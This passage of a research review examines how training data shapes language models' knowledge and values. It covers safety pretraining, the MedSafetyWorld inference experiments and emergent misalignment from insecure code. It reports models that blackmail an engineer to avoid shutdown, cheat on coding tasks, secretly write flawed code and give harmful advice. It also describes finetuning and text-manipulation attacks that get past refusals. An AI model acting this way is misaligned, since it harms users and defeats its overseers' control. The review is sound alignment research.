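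Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. They did not test this explanation, and introducing safety data later also meant using less of it in total. But they point out that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so the amount cannot explain the whole pattern.

The amount may also explain their TriviaQA scores, which were 12.7% for the model that saw the rewrites from the start, 10.0% and 5.8% for the two that started seeing them later, and 6.0% for the model that never saw them. The rewrites seem to have helped factual recall in this study, whereas in *Safety Pretraining* the score fell slightly when the researchers added rewrites. Similar models also scored very differently in the two studies, so the tests probably differed. The two studies therefore leave open whether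 this kind of rewriting preserves facts.

### Inferring what the developer removed

Both studies judge a corpus by the text it contains. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough, because a model can infer unsafe information from safe text. They tested this in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world where made-up relations link drugs, alone or in pairs, to health effects.

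Each relation can appear in two directions. The researchers count "Drug B leads to heart failure" as safe because it is a useful warning about a side effect. They count "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" as harmful because it answers someone who wants to harm another person. Both directions count as safe when the effect is a good one, such as lower blood pressure.

The researchers trained models with 135 million weights from scratch on different versions of this world's text, then taught them to refuse harmful requests. All the models refused when asked directly. The researchers then tried to get past the refusals, either by manipulating the text that the model continues or by finetuning the model on harmless examples. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model named a drug that had the harmful effect in this world. The table shows the success rates in percent.

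| Training text | Manipulated text | Harmless finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| All sentences about harmful effects removed | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Harmful sentences removed, safety reflections added | 7.6 | 2.2 |

The model in the first row had never read a sentence that went from a harmful effect to its cause. It had read the same relations from cause to effect, and it had read both directions for good effects, which could have taught it to reverse a sentence. Inferring a missing sentence from the remaining text is a form of propagation, and developers would want a model to be able to do the same after a knowledge edit.

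Better filtering cannot keep a model from learning facts that it can infer from the rest of its training data. "Drug B leads to heart failure" and "heart failure can be caused by drug B" state the same relation, so a model that knew only one would have incomplete knowledge. A developer who wants the model to know the side effect can train it not to answer harmful questions about what causes heart failure, but cannot expect to stop a model that reasons well from working out the answer. Likewise, deleting every sentence that places the Louvre in Paris would not stop a capable model from inferring the city from the remaining pages.

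Removing every mention of a harmful effect did prevent the inference, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues treat this as severe damage to the model's abilities. However, some of the ordinary questions were about harmful side effects, which this model had never read about. If those made up a third of the questions, a model that missed them all and still got 73.5% of the rest right would score about 49%. The drop therefore reflects the model's ignorance of side effects and does not show that its other knowledge suffered.

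In MedSafetyWorld, rewriting did worse than simple removal, the reverse of the result in *Safety Pretraining*. MedSafetyWorld's fixed template calls the harmful effect dangerous but still links it to the drug, so the model can learn the link from the warning. The Llama rewrites in *Safety Pretraining* are more varied, often lose such details, and spend many more words on why something is harmful. The tests also differ, since MedSafetyWorld checks whether a model names a particular drug and *Safety Pretraining* checks whether it goes along with many kinds of harmful requests.

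### Adding a running judgment to the text

Li and colleagues' own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, leaves the wording of the corpus unchanged. A small classifier labels each segment of about 100 words safe or unsafe, and the researchers insert the label after the segment. If the label is "unsafe", they also end the text there. They add the same labels to the answers used in post-training, so the model learns to label its own writing as it goes and to stop after an "unsafe" label.

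They also tried this on ordinary web text, training models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. In one test that manipulated the text the model continues, a model trained without reflections complied with 64.2% of harmful requests. Adding reflections only in post-training lowered the rate to 17.7%, and adding them in pretraining too lowered it to 7.5%. Average scores on six general tests were similar, at 47.6% without reflections and 46.8% with them.

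The published *Safety Pretraining* model did worse than the reflection model on these attacks and also refused some harmless requests, such as one for a nappy advertisement. *Safety Pretraining* had found no such problem on its own test. The model differed from Li and colleagues' models in its amount of pretraining and in its post-training, so these results do not isolate the effect of the rewritten pages.

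Reflection makes a model less likely to act on what it infers, but does not remove the knowledge. Li and colleagues' main tests assume that the developer controls how customers finetune and run the model. Removing that control raised the share of harmful requests that the reflection model fulfilled from 0% to 20.8% after harmless finetuning, and from 7.0% to 79.5% after harmful finetuning.

### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

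On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, proposed a much larger rewrite, meant to change facts. He wrote on X that a coming version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" (Business Today, 2025). xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. Musk's reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage" (Ngo, 2025).

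Musk also asked users to submit "divisive facts" for Grok's training, by which he meant claims that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true. The Decoder described the plan as one of a series of interventions in Grok's answers. In February 2025, an xAI employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change but said nobody had authorised it.

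In his post, Musk had suggested calling the new version Grok 4. On 10 July, the *Fortune* article *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) discussed his aims for a model of that name. The name does not show what xAI trained the model on, so it is not evidence that the company carried out the rewrite.

The rephrasing experiments offer limited guidance on such a project because they measured factual knowledge with questions that have agreed answers. Their checks also compare each rewrite with its source, so Yu and Xiong's count of key points would mark both corrected errors and new ones as contradictions. To tell the two apart, a developer needs a standard outside the corpus, and people do not agree on one for disputed claims. *Safety Pretraining* comes closest, since its rules selected some pages about politics and religion for rewriting, but its tests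 covered harmful requests and general ability, not the model's answers about those subjects.

If a rewriting model has a consistent bias, it will tend to make the same change wherever a subject comes up. In Krestnikov's experiments, models mostly failed to filter out such regular errors, so retraining on the rewritten text would be unlikely to correct them. The rewritten corpus might still contradict itself. Suppose the rewriter is biased towards the claim that raising the minimum wage never reduces employment, or that it always does. It can easily change a sentence in an economics paper that states the opposite. To make the corpus agree, it would also have to change the paper's tables, the later studies that reuse the data and the news reports about shops that hired or dismissed staff. Many of these never state the disputed claim, so a rewriter that checks for errors one passage at a time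 would probably leave them unchanged.

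## Changing a model's values through documents and narrow examples

The methods that teach a model that the Louvre is in Rome can also change how it behaves. A developer might add training documents in which AI systems accept a shutdown, or finetune an assistant on examples of honest advice. Checking how far such a change has spread is harder than it is for a fact, because no database lists what follows from a value. Researchers instead test the model in situations that the training data did not cover and count how often it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions or people's interests.

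### Adding documents about AI

The web contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or escape their control, in both science fiction and safety research. A model trained on them might learn to predict that AI assistants behave badly, and then behave that way itself when a prompt describes it as one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* on models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained the models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a mid-training stage on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents.

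The researchers trained one model on the unaltered text. For another, they used a program to remove documents about AI by searching for names such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI", and for pairs of words such as "robot" and "kills". This removed about 9% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. They trained two more models on the unaltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of synthetic documents, AI systems facing a high-stakes choice acted well, and in the other they acted badly. The documents also gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

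The test has 4,174 questions, each a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the old model's goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 article questions, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations. They generated none for the 1,503 textbook questions.

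The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent. In the tests after post-training, the prompt also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before post-training | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
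| Documents about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Before post-training, adding good examples lowered the rate on the article questions by 36 points, and removing documents about AI lowered it by 14. Tice and colleagues think the good examples did more because they often show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. The model trained on filtered text had read almost nothing about such decisions. *Safety Pretraining* gave a similar explanation for its finding that filtering alone made a model less safe, although filtering alone helped in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

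The added documents also closely resemble the test, and they nearly supply the answers to the article questions. The rate still fell by 34 points on the textbook questions, which had no documents of their own, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of answers. But both sets of questions cover well-known AI risks and offer the same kind of choice.

The starting rate of 44.7% is also less alarming than it looks, because guessing would give 50%. The model trained on unaltered text had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. The researchers tested every question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50% without preferring bad conduct. Some of the improvement from filtering could therefore come from a weaker position bias.

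The examples of bad behavior raised the rate by six percentage points on the article questions and hardly changed it on the textbook questions. Yet after post-training, the model that had seen them behaved better than the one trained on unaltered text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad conduct can make it easier for post-training to remove. They did not see this improvement when they added the examples only during mid-training, and the rate on article questions was 42.3% after post-training. They could afford only one training run for each model, so chance may explain some of these differences.

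### What the added documents did not change

The good examples modestly lowered the average score on seven ability tests, from 49% to 45%. The largest drops were on easy science questions (85% to 74%) and everyday physical reasoning (66% to 55%). With the documents added only during mid-training, the average fell to 47%, and the misalignment rate on article questions was 13.8% after post-training.

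The model's scores on a questionnaire measuring five broad personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness, barely changed. One set of fictional stories, which rewrote classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind and loyal AI companion, reduced misalignment much less than documents about high-stakes choices did.

Better post-training might achieve much the same result. With the same prompt, OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size with its own post-training, chose the misaligned action on 7.7% of the article questions, compared with 9.3% for the model trained on good examples.

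OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a harder test. The company trained copies of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 of the good or bad documents, then trained them to reason about mathematics, code and other problems. It left out safety training so that any remaining effect could only come from the documents. On the multiple-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller.

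The order disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad documents did better. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks they could complete only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind might make alignment a more prominent subject for the model. It also used far fewer documents than Tice and colleagues, so a larger set might have had a more lasting effect.

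### Insecure code and bad advice

In those experiments, changing a model's values took many documents, and the effect often stayed close to the documents' subject. A much smaller dataset can have a far broader effect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The finetuned model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code.

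These answers were a minority. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. In the teaching version, the assistant still writes flawed code, but to help the user instead of secretly harming them. This control experiment suggests that the model learned something about the assistant's intentions, and that the code itself was not the cause.

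Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later weakened this result in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for education. A legitimate reason for the request seems to have limited when the misalignment appeared without preventing it.

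Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same broad effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. In one example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

### Why a narrow habit becomes a general one

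A model could fit the insecure code in two ways. It could learn a narrow exception, inserting flaws when writing Python and otherwise behaving as before. It could also shift towards a malicious character who would write such code and do other harm. The training data do not distinguish between these two outcomes, because they contain no ordinary questions on which a malicious answer would increase the loss.

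The leading explanation is that a generally bad character is easier to learn, because the model already has it. Pretraining text includes many villains, frauds and sarcastic advisers, so giving such a persona slightly more weight makes all 6,000 answers more likely. To behave badly only in code, the model would have to learn both the bad habit and when to apply it.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for the persona in GPT-4o's activations. They broke the activations into about two million simpler features and looked for those that grew stronger after training on bad advice. The most influential one normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the finetuned models behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly and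 saw the model's behaviour change.

They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a reasoning model received only a score for each answer. Scores alone could hardly specify a new character in detail, which suggests that the training selected one the model could already represent. Nutter and colleagues add that training a pretrained model on bad advice produces a weight change that can make the assistant version misaligned too, though only when the change is scaled up to two and a half to three times its original strength. The tendency therefore doesn't depend on post-training.

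None of these experiments measures whether the persona is easier to learn than the exception. Researchers would have to train a model to misbehave in only one domain, then compare the size of the weight change and the number of examples that each solution needs.

### How much training it takes

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They did this twice, with different random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became more misaligned in both runs. Three did so in one run, and seven in neither.

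A model doesn't have to be large to become broadly misaligned. Tice and colleagues finetuned all four of their 6.9-billion-weight models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and it happened to all of them, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. Bad advice seems to be a stronger trigger than insecure code, perhaps because it is closer to the harmful answers that the tests measure.

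The amount of training also affects misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after 8 of 40 steps with no measurable misalignment, but it became misaligned later. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. However, an early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B, the other consistently affected model, behaved much like the fully trained one when given adversarial prompts.

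Another remedy is to mix in good examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two small models on three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary conversations making up half of the data. Only one of the six models became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and found that misalignment appeared when about 75% of the code was insecure, or 25% of the health advice was wrong. The villain feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad.

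Dubiński and colleagues explain why that feature may have been the better warning. They trained models on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations, then asked them the usual test questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
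| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The model learned from the good conversations when to behave well, and kept the malicious character for prompts that looked like the insecure code. A model can therefore learn an exception if its training data include both kinds of behaviour. The exception can still be broader than the behaviour in the training examples. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

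Later training on good examples can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment almost to zero with 120 examples of secure code, but they tested the model on ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Afterward, models could pass the standard test but still give misaligned answers to prompts with cues from code.

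### Training on a constitution and its reasons

Some developers now write down the values they want a model to have and train it on documents about those values. Anthropic calls its description of its Claude models' character and values a constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested this training on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so the agent could blackmail the engineer.

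Training on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. By contrast, fiction had a weak effect in Tice and colleagues' experiments. The Anthropic stories may have worked better because they narrate the character's reasoning and emotions, but Anthropic also used more capable models and different tests.

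The same researchers also compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave when tempted. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave in scenarios much like the test. The average misalignment rate over three kinds of scenario fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction to weigh ethical considerations openly, and trained the model on those answers without the instruction. The assistant refused in much the same way in the new answers but gave more reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%.

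In the best dataset, users rather than the AI faced the ethical dilemmas. They asked for advice, and the assistant replied with reasons that fit the constitution. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misalignment about as much as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

These results support the idea that reasons help a value spread, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The added instruction also asked for honesty about uncertainty and deference to people, so it changed the values in the answers as well as the explanations. For the advice dataset, the most important step was a final rewrite to fit the constitution. Without it, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the first drafts presumably gave reasons too. A cleaner test would keep every decision the same and replace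 only the explanations with other text of equal length.

Nutter and colleagues cite *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that adding synthetic documents before post-training helps aligned behaviour to generalise. They also tested models from *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026). These models had 120 billion weights and learned from an equal mixture of constitutional documents and ordinary text. Before post-training, their blackmail rate was 0%, compared with 19% for a control model trained on ordinary text alone. After post-training with reinforcement learning, the rates rose to 32.5% and 45%, and much of the benefit was lost.

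At Anthropic, by contrast, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which would reinforce what the documents had taught, while OpenAI's later training rewarded correct solutions to technical problems. A value learned from documents may therefore need support from later training, at least in the situations where the developer wants the model to act on it.

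### Do values spread further than facts?

Training a model to write insecure code can make it praise dictators, whereas changing one fact with a ROME edit often doesn't change its answer to a follow-up question. But the two experiments use very different amounts of training, and the contrast weakens when other cases are included.

| What the researchers trained | Training data | Effect beyond the training data |
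|---|---|---|
| A new school for one person, in the artificial world | One sentence, repeated for 40 steps | 1% of occupations correct |
| One false fact, by SDF | 40,000 documents | Model used the claim in most related tasks |
| Insecure code | 6,000 answers | 6% of answers misaligned on the questions fixed in advance |
| Refusals in tempting scenarios | About 10,000 conversations | Misalignment fell from 22% to 15% |
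| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | Misalignment fell from 22% to about 1% |
| Well-behaved AI, OpenAI's test | 230,000 documents | No consistent change in agents' behaviour |

Although facts can spread widely with enough varied documents, values can spread too little. The refusals, for example, barely worked even in scenarios similar to those in the training data. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Direct training on such scenarios brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

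The amount of data cannot explain the whole pattern either, since 6,000 answers containing insecure code had a broader effect than OpenAI's 230,000 documents. Those answers came last in training and showed the assistant itself misbehaving, whereas OpenAI's documents described other AI systems and came before a long period of further training.

The measures also exaggerate the contrast. After ROME edits, GPT-J answered 7.4% of the multi-step questions in MQuAKE correctly, which researchers called a failure to spread. People see a 6% rate of misaligned answers as alarming spread because they expect almost none from an assistant. Misalignment is also easier to detect, since thousands of different answers would count as harmful, while a question about a company's headquarters has only one correct city.

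Fact edits and training on insecure code probably still differ after allowing for dose and measurement. A fact edit succeeds only if the model also draws its logical consequences, and a model can place the Louvre in Rome without working out which river runs past it. The effects of training on insecure code can spread by association alone. A security flaw doesn't logically imply admiration for Nazis, but the same sort of character might be responsible for both. When fact edits spread wrongly, they also spread by association, as when GPT-2 linked Barack Obama with Rome or Qwen3-14B began to treat Harry Potter as real. On this reading, training affects whatever the model already groups together, and a persona is an unusually large group.

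A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same number of conversations in the same format. One copy would see conversations that assume a false fact, and the other would see conversations that show a bad habit. Researchers could then count how many related and unrelated answers changed in each copy. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

### Consistency among a model's values

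These studies also did not test whether a model's values remain logically consistent after training. They measured how often a model chose well, which can increase even if its principles and decisions still conflict.

Two values can favor different actions without contradicting each other. A person can care about both honesty and kindness and still have to choose between them when a friend asks about a bad haircut. A model contradicts itself when its final judgments cannot all be true. This would happen if it accepted that an assistant must never hide a failed test from a user, agreed that leaving the failure out of a report would hide it, and still approved of leaving it out.

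The closest evidence concerns whether a model expresses the same values in every context. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to format the answer as a Python string changed how GPT-4o responded when offered a wish. The format has no bearing on what an assistant should want, so a model with one set of values would not change its answer because of it. GPT-4o's behavior here resembles that of a model that places the Louvre in Rome or Paris depending on how the question is worded.

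Kutasov and colleagues found a milder version of this after training on the constitution. Models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The model had evidently learned a description of Claude's values without always applying it to itself.

Preference decisiveness is the closest thing to a general score, and it fell sharply after training on documents about an invented company. Nutter and colleagues measured it in the 120-billion-weight models after the first stage of post-training. The model trained on constitutional documents scored 57, compared with 62 for its control. The slightly lower score could reflect more indifference, more contradiction or ordinary variation between training runs.

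A direct test could use the same method as the tests of factual consequences. Researchers would ask a model for a principle, for the facts of a case and for a verdict, each in a separate conversation, and count how often the three conflict. They could also look for circular preferences, such as choosing honesty over obedience, obedience over kindness and kindness over honesty when the stakes are the same. As with facts, the result that matters is how much the training changes these inconsistencies.
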